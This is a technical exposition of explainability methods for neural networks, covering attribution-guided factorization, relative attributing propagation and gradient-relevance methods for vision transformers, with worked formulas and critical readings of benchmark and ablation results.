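Softmax-gradient LRP does badly when the target is a minor part of the picture, because the penalty from the predicted class overwhelms it. AGF avoids this by replacing the logits $S_n$ with new scores before applying the softmax. For target class $t$,

$$s_n=S_t\exp\!\left(-\frac12\Big(\frac{S_n-S_t}{\sigma}\Big)^2\right),\qquad \sigma=\max_m|S_m-S_t| .$$

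The target keeps its own logit as its score. If that logit is positive, every other class scores between $0.61\,S_t$ and $S_t$, and classes with logits closest to the target's score highest. The target therefore always comes out on top, whatever the network predicted. (If the target's logit is negative, the order reverses and the target comes last.)

Let $\hat y$ be the softmax of these scores. The starting relevance of each neuron just below the logits is its activation times the gradient of $\hat y_t$:

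$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial \hat y_t}{\partial a_i}.$$

In the small network, class A has a logit of 9 and class B has a logit of 3, so the ordinary softmax gives B a probability of 0.0025. The new scores are $3e^{-1/2}=1.82$ for A and 3 for B, which raises B's probability to 0.77.

If you treat $\sigma$ as a constant when differentiating, the formula has the odd side effect of counting evidence for a class with a higher logit than the target slightly in the target's favour. This happens because raising the higher logit moves it further from the target's, which lowers that class's score. In the small network, $h_2$ gets a starting relevance of 0.11 for class B, although it lowers B's logit.

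### Two ways to pass relevance down

With $R_j$ as the relevance arriving at neuron $j$ in the layer above, the two relevance terms are

$$C_i=\sum_j\frac{|a_iw_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'}|a_{i'}w_{i'j}|}R_j,\qquad A_i=\sum_j\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{i'}|w_{i'j}|}R_j .$$

(The general propagation rule in the paper has a denominator that also sums over the neurons above. That version would not conserve relevance, so these formulas use the standard denominator, as Chefer and colleagues do in their later paper.)

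Suppose $h_2$ has a relevance of 3. Its inputs contribute 4 and −1, so $C$ splits the relevance into 2.4 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$. The z+ rule gave $x_2$ no relevance, but $C$ counts an input that lowers a neuron's value as much as one that raises it by the same amount. The weights are 2 and −1, so $A$ splits the relevance into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

Gur and colleagues include $A$ because shallow layers respond strongly to edges and other local features that carry little information about the class. $C$ follows those strong activations, while $A$ treats every activation as 1, so its maps are blurrier and less concentrated on edges. $A$ resembles the flat rule but keeps the sizes of the weights.

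Neither term adds new class information. The fractions are never negative and are the same for every class, so the convergence argument of Sixt and colleagues applies to a chain of either term. Removing the activations, as $A$ does, doesn't prevent convergence.

### Foreground and background

The factorization step starts with a grid of activations and a map that marks each position as foreground or background according to the sign of $C$. AGF divides the activations by their maximum and passes them through a sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Each position $p$ now has a list of channel values, $h_p$. AGF averages these lists over the foreground to get a typical foreground pattern $r_f$, and over the background to get $r_b$. It then looks for the mixture of the two patterns that best reproduces each position:

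$$h_p\approx w_f\,r_f+w_b\,r_b .$$

Least squares gives the weights, and AGF sets any negative weight to zero. The position's score is $w_f-w_b$, or zero if this difference is negative.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with a typical foreground pattern of $(0.7,\,0.5)$ and a typical background pattern of $(0.5,\,0.7)$. A position with values $(0.65,\,0.55)$ is three quarters foreground and one quarter background, so it scores 0.5, even if $C$ marked it as background. The factorization can therefore correct individual mistakes in $C$ if $C$ is right about most positions.

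This factorization is a simplified form of non-negative matrix factorization, which normally finds the patterns and the weights together. Here the averages determine the patterns, so one formula gives the weights.

AGF does the same with the gradients of $\hat y_t$ to get $F_g$. This may help in cases like the cat's ear and the fence, where an edge channel's gradients cancelled in Grad-CAM's average. AGF averages the foreground and background separately, but the gradients still cancel unless $C$ has different signs on the ear and the fence, which puts them on different sides. The gradient term thus depends on $C$, the part of the method with the least class information.

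The product $M$ does not need this guidance. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and averages over the $K$ channels:

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1K\sum_k a_{k,p}\,\frac{\partial\hat y_t}{\partial a_{k,p}}\Big)^+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. AGF then divides the map by its maximum. Like LayerCAM, $M$ picks out the ear and not the fence, but it is only as clean as the gradient at each position.

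### Saliency bias and the residual

Strong activations tend to concentrate an attribution map on the most prominent object, which hides the support for other classes. Gur and colleagues call this "saliency bias". In a picture of a dog and a cat where the network predicts "dog", the dog's activations can dominate the map for "cat" as well.

Both $F_a$ and $M$ contain the activations, so AGF damps them according to $C$. The residual is

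$$r=A+F_g+\frac{F_a+M}{1+e^{-C}} .$$

The fraction scales $F_a+M$ by a factor close to 1 where $C$ is large and positive, 0.5 where $C$ is zero, and close to 0 where $C$ is large and negative. If $F_a$ is 0.8 on both animals, and $C$ is 2 on the cat and −2 on the dog, damping reduces $F_a$ to 0.70 on the cat and 0.10 on the dog. $A$ and $F_g$ are not damped, since neither uses the layer's activations directly. $C$ is not damped in the final relevance either, although it does use them.

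Pictures of the separate terms give the idea some support. In one image where the network predicted "dog" and AGF explained "cat", $F_a$ also highlighted the dog at some layers, which was the main visible difference between $F_a$ and $F_g$. In these pictures, the residual picks out objects best in deep layers and becomes more like texture in shallow ones.

Gur and colleagues call saliency bias the underlying reason for the failures of earlier explanation methods, but a few pictures are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Maps for different classes would converge even if all the activations were equal, so strong activations can't be the whole explanation. They may explain why the shared map highlights the most prominent object.

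### The conservation shift

Adding the residual to $C$ changes the total relevance. AGF restores it by spreading the excess evenly:

$$R_i=C_i+r_i-\frac{\sum_{i'}r_{i'}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons for which $C$ is not zero, and only those neurons pay the deduction.

Suppose two neurons have $C=(3,\,0.2)$ and a residual of $(2,\,0)$. Their sum is $(5,\,0.2)$. The residual adds 2 to the total, so subtracting 1 from each neuron restores the original total of 3.2 and gives $(4,\,-0.8)$.

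The second neuron has gone from slightly positive to clearly negative because it got less of the residual than average, not because the calculation identified it as evidence against the class. A negative value in an AGF map therefore means "less relevant than the rest", whereas in LRP-0 it means that a neuron lowered the score. AGF also needs the shift because, without negative values, the next layer's factorization would have few positions to assign to the background.

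The shift would restore the total even if the residual were random. That total comes from $\hat y_t$ instead of the logit, so the final map doesn't sum to the class's score.

### Relative attributing propagation

The shift and the use of absolute contributions both come from relative attributing propagation (RAP), which uses no gradients. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by the way positive and negative relevance landed on the same parts of the object when propagated separately under the alpha-beta rule. Combining the two cancelled much of the relevance and left positive and negative specks side by side.

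RAP ranks neurons by how much they influence the output, regardless of direction. Just below the logits, it takes the absolute value of each neuron's contribution and rescales the results so that they still add up to the logit. For class B of the small network, the contributions are $(6,\,-3)$, which add up to 3. Their absolute values are $(6,\,3)$, and rescaling these to a total of 3 gives $(2,\,1)$.

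From there on, each neuron passes its full relevance to its positive contributors, as in the z+ rule. It also passes an extra amount to its negative contributors, equal to its relevance times their share of the absolute contributions. If $h_2$ has a relevance of 3, it passes 3 to $x_1$ and $3\times\tfrac15=0.6$ to $x_2$. The extra 0.6 breaks conservation, so RAP subtracts 0.3 from each, leaving $(2.7,\,0.3)$. Repeating this over many layers pushes the least influential neurons below zero. (At the pixels, RAP switches to the bounded-pixel rule.)

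This produces clean maps, with the object in red and the background in blue. On the annotated ImageNet images, RAP had a mean intersection-over-union of 62.23 with VGG-16, compared with 55.78 for the z+ rule. RAP's score is close to the 64.22 of a method trained specifically to outline objects.

Removing the signs also removes class information. For class A of the small network, RAP's hidden relevances are $(6,\,3)$, three times those for class B. Every later step is linear in the relevance, so the whole map for A is three times the map for B. The z+ rule, by contrast, gave the two classes slightly different patterns. In a real network, output weights differ in size between classes, so RAP's maps need not be identical, but they looked similar for both classes in the two-object pictures that Gur and colleagues tried.

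AGF can be seen as RAP with a class-specific starting point and a residual that contains gradients. Shir Gur and Lior Wolf helped develop both methods.

### Results on VGG-19 and PASCAL VOC

Gur and colleagues compared AGF with other methods on the same tests they used for Grad-CAM at three depths. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Perturbation AUC, predicted class | Perturbation AUC, target class | ImageNet pixel accuracy | ImageNet mAP | VOC pixel accuracy | VOC mAP |
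|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |
| Contrastive LRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |

AGF comes first in every column, and no other method comes close to doing so, but the size of its lead varies widely. In the perturbation test for the predicted class, it beats RAP, which doesn't use gradients, by 0.2. For the target class, it beats RAP by 1.3 but Grad-CAM by only 0.6. Each rival is nearly as good as AGF on one of the two tests, while AGF does well on both.

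The segmentation results are the best evidence in the table that AGF combines the advantages of both signals. On PASCAL VOC, AGF's mAP is 4.2 points above Grad-CAM's and 6.3 above RAP's. PASCAL VOC pictures often contain several kinds of object, so a map that ignores the class should do worse there, and a coarse map should miss the outlines.

The pixel accuracy figures need some care because the methods use different cutoffs. For methods that produce both positive and negative values, such as AGF and RAP, Gur and colleagues counted every positive value as part of the object. For methods with only positive values, such as Grad-CAM and LRP, they used the map's mean as the cutoff. The shift in AGF and RAP makes zero a useful cutoff, so some of their advantage in pixel accuracy may come from a better cutoff. The mAP figures aren't affected by this difference.

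Comparing AGF with Grad-CAM also means comparing maps from different depths. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that a method which stops at a deep layer has an easier task, because it explains a much shallower network. When the paper compared methods at the same layer, some of their differences essentially vanished. AGF scores higher despite having the harder task, which counts in its favour, but the table doesn't show whether the shallow layers contributed to the higher score. Stopping AGF at Grad-CAM's layer and enlarging the map could test this.

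Of the methods Gur and colleagues compared, AGF separated the classes most clearly in pictures with two objects. Contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP also separated them, but highlighted mostly edges and didn't clearly distinguish the object from its background.

### How much do the gradients add?

To see what each part of AGF contributes, Gur and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and repeated the negative perturbation test for the predicted class.

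| Version of AGF | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 |
| $C$ alone, with no residual | 38.2 |
| Without $A$ | 34.6 |
| Without $F_a$ | 37.5 |
| Without $F_g$ | 37.1 |
| Without $M$ | 37.2 |
| Without the damping factor | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM term in place of the residual | 37.1 |

$C$ alone scores 38.2, and adding the whole residual raises the score by only 0.7. Leaving out any part of the residual lowers the score below that of $C$ alone, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the missing part is useful.

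The largest drop comes from removing $A$, which contains no gradients. The remaining terms ($C$, the two factorization terms and $M$) together score 3.6 points less than $C$ alone. So on this test, adding the gradient and activation terms to $C$ lowers the score unless $A$ is also included. They may add noise and texture at shallow layers, which the blurrier $A$ smooths over. Another possible reason is that the terms have no tuned weights, so removing one changes the balance among the others. In that case, the drop from removing a term doesn't measure what the term contributes by itself.

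A version with $C$ and $A$ but neither $F_g$ nor $M$ would show what the layer-by-layer gradients add, but the results don't include one. If it scored close to 38.9, the gradients would be adding almost nothing to this result.

The test also puts the gradients at a disadvantage. They are meant to make the map class-specific, but the test uses the predicted class, which is usually the most prominent object, so class-specificity matters less. RAP scores 38.7 on this test with maps that hardly depend on the class. The same ablation with the target class, or on PASCAL VOC, would be far more informative.

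AGF's improvement from 38.9 to 40.0 when the target class replaces the predicted one could come from the starting relevance rather than the layer-by-layer gradients. Contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP change little except the start of the backward pass, and they improve by 1.8 and 2.5 points in the same comparison. Their lower scores leave more room for improvement, but their gains show that a class-specific start can produce an improvement of this size. The ablation never replaces AGF's start with an ordinary one. Since that start is itself a gradient, AGF's class-specificity could come from gradients even if computing them at every layer adds little.

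Replacing the residual with a Grad-CAM term lowers the score to 37.1, so AGF's way of using gradients is better than simply adding Grad-CAM to the relevance. This is reasonable evidence for the residual as a whole, but weaker evidence for the gradients in it, because the replacement also removes $A$, the most valuable term.

### Networks trained without labels

Gur and colleagues also applied AGF to three self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels and have no logit for a class such as "cat" to explain. Two of them, SeLa and SCAN, sort images into groups that the network forms itself. The third, RotNet, learns by predicting how far a picture is rotated.

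The method compares each image with its nearest neighbour, the image with the most similar activations just before the output. It subtracts the neighbour's activations from the image's, feeds the difference to the network's own classifier, and explains the class that scores highest. The subtraction is meant to emphasise whatever is unique to the image.

In the negative perturbation test, AGF scored 37.8 on SeLa and 38.1 on SCAN, compared with 37.2 and 37.4 for RAP with the same procedure. Without subtracting the neighbour's activations, AGF's scores fell to 36.9 and 37.0. Adding those activations was nearly as good as subtracting them, with scores of 37.4 and 37.9. If the benefit came mainly from isolating what is unique to the image, adding them should not have helped.

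AGF also outlined objects better than the other methods on these networks, except on RotNet, where its pixel accuracy was slightly lower. Gur and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks learn where objects are without being given their locations. For RotNet, they used labels to train a simple classifier on top of each layer and found that the maps matched the objects better at deeper layers.

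### Using the gradient only once

At about the same time, RAP's lead author, Nam, proposed a different fix with Choi and Lee. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (Nam, Choi and Lee, 2020) acknowledges that RAP does not distinguish between the classes a network predicts. Their method, RSP, uses class gradients only at the last convolutional layer and relies on relevance propagation below it.

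RSP begins like Grad-CAM, by multiplying each activation by its channel's average gradient, but it doesn't add the channels together. It computes these products for the target class and for every other class the network predicts, then subtracts the other classes' products from the target's. If the network predicts both "person" and "dog" for an image, the map for "person" starts with positive relevance on the person and negative relevance on the dog.

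Some neurons on the dog will still have positive relevance, because the sign can differ between channels at the same position. At each layer, RSP sets a neuron's relevance to zero if its sign conflicts with that of the total relevance at its position. Otherwise, the positive and negative relevance on the dog would cancel as they propagate toward the input, and the separation would fade. RSP propagates the remaining positive and negative relevance separately and applies a shift like RAP's at each layer.

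On PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG-16, the brightest point of RSP's map fell on the right object 84.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 76.6% for the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop. RSP therefore finds the right object almost as well as Grad-CAM while continuing down to the first convolutional layer. This suggests that one class-specific signal at a deep layer can be enough if the rules below it preserve the difference between classes.

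RSP's advantage over RAP in outlining objects is less certain. On the annotated ImageNet images, RSP had a mean intersection-over-union of 60.81, compared with 59.46 for RAP. But the original RAP paper reported 62.23 on the same images, using different software. The two RAP results differ by about twice RSP's improvement. AGF's published results use pixel accuracy and mAP, so they don't show whether adding gradients at every layer works better than RSP's single use of them.

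### Later work

Such methods have been hard to classify in reviews. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions RSP and softmax-gradient LRP but excludes them from its survey, because these methods use gradients as a component but are not designed to improve gradient-based explanation.

*Explainability Guided Multi-Site COVID-19 CT Classification* (Ali, Shaharabany and Wolf, 2021) used attribution maps to improve a classifier for lung scans. Two of its three authors had worked on AGF, but the paper used class activation mapping for all three of its techniques. These techniques add up the map's values over boxes or small patches, so pixel-level detail mattered little.

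Gur and Wolf also worked on the transformer method of Chefer and colleagues, which still combines gradients and relevance inside the network but does not use factorization, an input-independent term or a shift.

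## How are gradients and relevance combined across transformer attention layers?

Attribution-guided factorization merges gradients and relevance on the grids of a convolutional network. In a transformer, the natural place to merge them is the attention map, the matrix of weights a layer uses to mix information between tokens. Every head in every block has its own attention map, so a method also has to combine these maps into one.

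### Tokens, heads and skip connections

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds a classification token, which doesn't come from any patch. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks.

In each block, every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are three short lists of numbers. The block compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The token then receives the average of all the values, using those weights:

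$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad O=AV.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Each block runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned weights and attention map. Skip connections add the input of each step to its output, which carries each token's earlier information forward. After the last block, the classifier uses only the classification token.

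The simplest attribution map, raw attention, is the classification token's row of the last attention map. By the last block, each token has collected information from many others, so a high weight on the token that started as a cat's ear doesn't mean that the ear mattered.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention maps of all heads in a block, then mix the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection. Multiplying the matrices of all $B$ blocks gives the rollout:

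$$\hat A^{(b)}=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12\,\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(b,h)},\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(B)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)} .$$

Suppose the classification token gives a weight of 0.6 to a cat patch in the top block, and the cat patch gives a weight of 0.4 to a dog patch in the block below. After both weights are halved, the path from the dog patch through the cat patch to the classification token has a strength of $0.3\times0.2=0.06$. The matrix product adds up the strengths of all such paths.

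Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and compared these changes with the attention scores. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

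Rollout treats the network as a linear mixing of tokens and ignores the values, the feed-forward layers inside each block and the classifier. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how attention spreads information, not how the tokens change. The formula also doesn't depend on the class, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. Rollout also can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In one sentence about an article on large systems, it gave high scores to both "article", the subject, and "systems", which points to the wrong verb form. Abnar and Zuidema suggested that gradient-based methods could adjust the attention weights.

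### Why LRP needs new rules

LRP can trace a class's score through the parts of the network that rollout ignores. But its usual rules assume a ReLU network made of weighted sums. Transformers differ from such networks in several ways, and Chefer and colleagues address each in turn.

Transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can be negative. The standard ReLU version of the z+ rule takes the positive part of each activation and each weight before multiplying them. It therefore misses the positive contribution of a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight. Chefer and colleagues select contributions by the sign of the product instead.

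Skip connections bring back the cancellation problem of LRP-0. When a skip connection adds $u$ and $v$, $u$ receives a fraction $u/(u+v)$ of the relevance. With $u=100$ and $v=-99$, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. Every transformer block has two skip connections, so this can happen twice per block.

Propagating relevance through a matrix product does not conserve total relevance. In the attention output $O=AV$, both factors depend on the input, so both receive relevance. In the scalar product $0.5\times4=2$, for example, setting either factor to zero makes the result zero, so each factor receives all the relevance and the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues prove that this also happens with full matrices.

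They solve both problems with one normalization. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevances that the ordinary rule gives to the two sides, and let $R$ be the total that arrived from above. Then

$$\bar R^{u}_i=R^{u}_i\;\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\;\frac{R}{S_u},$$

and likewise for $v$. In a matrix product, the two totals are equal, so each side keeps half. In the skip connection above, 100 and −99 become 0.503 and 0.497. The second number has changed sign because the formula divides by a negative total.

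The normalization controls the total relevance on each side but not the individual values. Suppose $u=(100,-99)$ and $v=(-99,100)$, and each entry of $u+v$ receives a relevance of 1. The ordinary rule gives $(100,-99)$ to $u$ and $(-99,100)$ to $v$. Both totals are already 1, so the normalization changes nothing and the large values remain.

### Gradient times relevance

The first method of Chefer and colleagues, usually called Transformer Attribution, starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and propagates it down to every attention map. An ordinary backward pass supplies the gradient of the class's output with respect to the same maps. Every entry of every attention map now has a relevance and a gradient. The method multiplies them, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the results across blocks, as rollout does:

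$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\nabla A^{(b,h)}\odot R^{(b,h)}\Big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(B)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)} .$$

In a block with two heads, one entry might have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 and gradients of +1 and −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.4. Setting the negative product to zero leaves 0.6 and 0, which average to 0.3. For a second class with the same relevances but gradients of −1 and +1, the result is 0.2. Averaging before removing negatives would have given 0.1 for the first class and 0 for the second.

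The order matters because one head may provide evidence for a class at the same place where another provides evidence against it. The method keeps the opposing evidence from reducing the supporting evidence. It also counts a negative relevance with a negative gradient as support, which is harder to justify.

The attribution map is the classification token's row of $C$, without the entry for the token itself. For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a 14-by-14 grid, which the method enlarges by interpolation. A Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has the same resolution. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that any method built on attention maps is limited to patch resolution, because attention connects whole patches. Transformer Attribution therefore does not use relevance propagation's ability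 to reach single pixels. The final map also does not conserve relevance, since neither multiplying by gradients nor adding the identity preserves the total.

### Results on ViT

Chefer and colleagues ran the perturbation tests on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation set, and the segmentation tests on the annotated ImageNet images. The "partial LRP" baseline stops at the last attention map and displays that map's relevance. For the Grad-CAM baseline, they treated the heads of the last attention map as channels, because the gradient at the network's final output is zero for every token except the classification token.

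| Method | Negative AUC, predicted / target (higher is better) | Positive AUC, predicted / target (lower is better) | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 / – | 23.99 / – | 67.84 | 80.24 |
| Rollout | 53.10 / – | 20.05 / – | 73.54 | 84.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 / 42.02 | 34.06 / 33.56 | 64.44 | 71.60 |
| LRP to the pixels | 43.49 / 43.49 | 41.94 / 41.93 | 51.09 | 55.68 |
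| Partial LRP | 50.49 / 50.49 | 19.64 / 19.64 | 76.31 | 84.67 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 / 55.04 | 17.03 / 16.04 | 79.70 | 86.03 |

Transformer Attribution performs best on every measure, but rollout comes within about one point of it on the negative test and on mAP, even though rollout does not use the target class. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so finding that object is most of the task. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) makes this argument for using rollout, alongside a gradient-weighted version, on photographs of single birds.

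The advantage is clearer in class-specific attribution. Switching to the target class improves Transformer Attribution by about one point on both perturbation tests, but it doesn't improve partial LRP, even though partial LRP uses the relevance at the last attention map. Relevance evidently stops carrying class information almost as soon as it leaves the classifier, so the class information in Transformer Attribution must come mainly from the gradients.

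The LRP baseline that propagates relevance all the way to the pixels uses the original rules, without the changes made for transformers. Its poor scores show that the rules needed changing, but not how well relevance from the modified rules would perform by itself at the pixel level.

Chefer and colleagues also tested Transformer Attribution on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified a positive or negative rating. It matched the marked words better than every baseline, and its maps could highlight the evidence for either rating. Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite rating, and rollout mostly highlighted a separator token. Some of the maps look odd because the model splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which support different ratings.

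To see what each part contributes, they tried three reduced versions, all with maps for the predicted class:

| Version | Negative AUC | Positive AUC | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 | 86.03 |
| Attention in place of the gradient | 52.88 | 18.23 | 77.66 | 85.66 |
| Last block only | 52.43 | 18.01 | 78.32 | 85.25 |
| One block near the input only | 37.42 | 27.33 | 60.30 | 73.63 |

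Replacing the gradients lowers the method's score on the negative test by 1.28 points, slightly below rollout. This probably understates the gradients' value because, like the AGF ablation, the test covers only the predicted class. Applying the method to the last block alone works nearly as well as applying it to the whole network, and better than raw attention, Grad-CAM or partial LRP, which use the same block. Applying it only to the block near the input works far worse. Grad-CAM on VGG-19 also got much worse at shallower layers, so the problem affects both convolutional and attention networks.

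One version is missing from this table. Nothing in it keeps the gradients and removes the relevance.

### Replacing relevance with attention

The same authors ran that experiment a few months later. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the relevance of each entry with the attention weight itself:

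$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(h)}\odot A^{(h)}\big)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R .$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs once per block from the input upward. This gives the same product of matrices as before, with a different $\bar A$. The method, Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP needs special code for every layer of the network. GAE contains no LRP, although the paper calls $R$ a relevancy map and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* classes both methods as relevance propagation.

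On ViT-Base, the two methods are almost level:

| Method | Negative AUC, predicted / target (higher is better) | Positive AUC, predicted / target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 / 55.04 | 17.03 / 16.04 |
| GAE | 54.61 / 55.67 | 17.32 / 16.72 |

GAE is slightly better on the negative test and slightly worse on the positive one. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP is unnecessary.

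GAE also handles cross-attention, where tokens of one kind attend to tokens of another. DETR, an object detector, has one set of tokens for the image and another set, called object queries, for the things it might detect. In each cross-attention layer, the queries collect information from the image. By then, self-attention has already mixed the queries with one another and the image tokens with one another, so GAE multiplies by the accumulated mixing on both sides:

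$$R^{qi}\leftarrow R^{qi}+\big(\bar R^{qq}\big)^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},$$

where $q$ stands for the queries and $i$ for the image tokens. The bars on the two $R$ matrices mark a rescaling. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values small, so the identity inside each matrix would drown them out. GAE subtracts the identity, scales every row to sum to 1 and adds the identity back. Each row of $R^{qi}$ is then the map for one detected object.

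Chefer and colleagues turned these maps into object outlines for the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. The test was easier than usual because they left out results for small objects and counted an outline as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least 0.2, rather than the standard 0.5.

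### Is LRP unnecessary?

The large gap on DETR is poor evidence for dropping LRP, because the two methods differ in how many attention maps they use as well as in how they weight each map. Transformer Attribution has no rules for cross-attention, so the version in this comparison used only the last cross-attention map, while GAE accumulated all of them.

An ablation suggests that accumulation matters a good deal. When Chefer and colleagues removed the self-attention terms from the cross-attention rule, so that it only summed $\bar A$ across layers, the average precision was still 11.5. But they did not run DETR with both LRP and the new rules, which would have separated the two effects.

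They ran that version on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures and has cross-attention between words and image regions. For 10,000 questions, they removed either image regions or words and tracked the accuracy of the answers.

| Test | Transformer Attribution | New rules with LRP | GAE (new rules, no LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, negative AUC (higher is better) | 61.46 | 62.41 | 63.24 |
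| Image, positive AUC (lower is better) | 52.75 | 51.10 | 51.10 |
| Text, negative AUC (higher is better) | 48.24 | 48.25 | 48.70 |
| Text, positive AUC (lower is better) | 21.68 | 21.68 | 21.61 |

On the image tests, the new rules improve the scores by 0.95 and 1.65 points. Dropping LRP improves the negative score by a further 0.83 and leaves the positive score unchanged. Neither change matters much on the text tests, which depend mostly on self-attention. LRP never helps in this table, though it did help slightly on the positive test with ViT, by 0.29 points for the predicted class and 0.68 for the target class.

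The conclusion holds for these models and tests because of the ViT and LXMERT results, not the more impressive DETR ones. There is also a plausible explanation for it. The partial LRP scores suggest that relevance at an attention map hardly depends on the class, and attention weights don't depend on it at all. In both methods, the gradient provides the class-specific information, and the other factor mainly indicates which connections were strong in the forward pass, which attention weights can do with much less computation.

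GAE multiplies the attention map by its gradient. This is gradient × input with the attention map as the input, and LRP-0 computes the same product in a ReLU network without biases. In that sense, GAE keeps a simple form of relevance and drops only the elaborate rules. The experiments don't test other rules, such as those of AttnLRP. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes AttnLRP's rules as passing relevance back through the softmax and both matrix products of an attention head.

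### Which gradients to keep

Both methods discard negative products, and the papers give little reason for it. Cui and colleagues tried alternatives on GAE and found that with the absolute value of the gradient, the maps still separated objects from background but no longer distinguished classes. This makes sense, since the gradient's sign shows whether a connection helps or hurts a class.

With the full signed gradient, the results depended on how many objects the picture contained. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "zebra" was positive on the zebra and negative on the elephant, with less background noise than GAE's map. When the picture contained only one object, the map failed to cover it. Cui and colleagues explain that all the other classes then rely on the same part of the picture, so evidence for and against the target falls in the same place.

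Their remedy is to place a zebra picture beside the original. On 5,000 such pairs, signed gradients did about as well as GAE on the positive test and clearly better on the negative one. The negative test favours signed gradients here because it removes the zebra first when a map gives it negative values, and the zebra is the biggest distraction from the right answer.

Explaining the difference between two logits proved more useful. One ImageNet picture of a bald eagle is labeled "kite", another bird of prey. The map for the difference between the two classes showed that the model used the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues then found many bald eagles among the training pictures for "kite".

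*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* adapts a contrastive method to gradient-weighted rollout, starting from the softmax output. This applies the idea behind contrastive LRP to attention. The resulting maps were more detailed in some cases, but the contrast made little difference for a picture of sushi and ramen, where one class dominated.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly keep the structure of rollout and change where the gradient enters. *GMAR* (2025) uses class gradients to give each head a single weight before rollout. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, give each patch a weight instead. Their method, DAP, computes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it so that each patch $j$ has a weight $d_j$ between 0 and 1, and applies these weights in every block:

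$$T_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k\tilde A_{ik}\,d_k},$$

where $\tilde A$ is the average attention map plus the identity. The product of the $T$ matrices is the final result. (The paper also multiplies by $d_i$, but that factor cancels.)

Jo and colleagues compared methods on 800 ImageNet images with ViT-Base. Deletion removes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, insertion adds them first, and both track the model's confidence. Class sensitivity compares the ranking of patches for the predicted class with the ranking for the runner-up. The printed formula would give 0.5 for identical rankings, but rollout, which ranks patches the same way for every class, scores 0.000, so zero must mean identical rankings.

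| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.000 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 |
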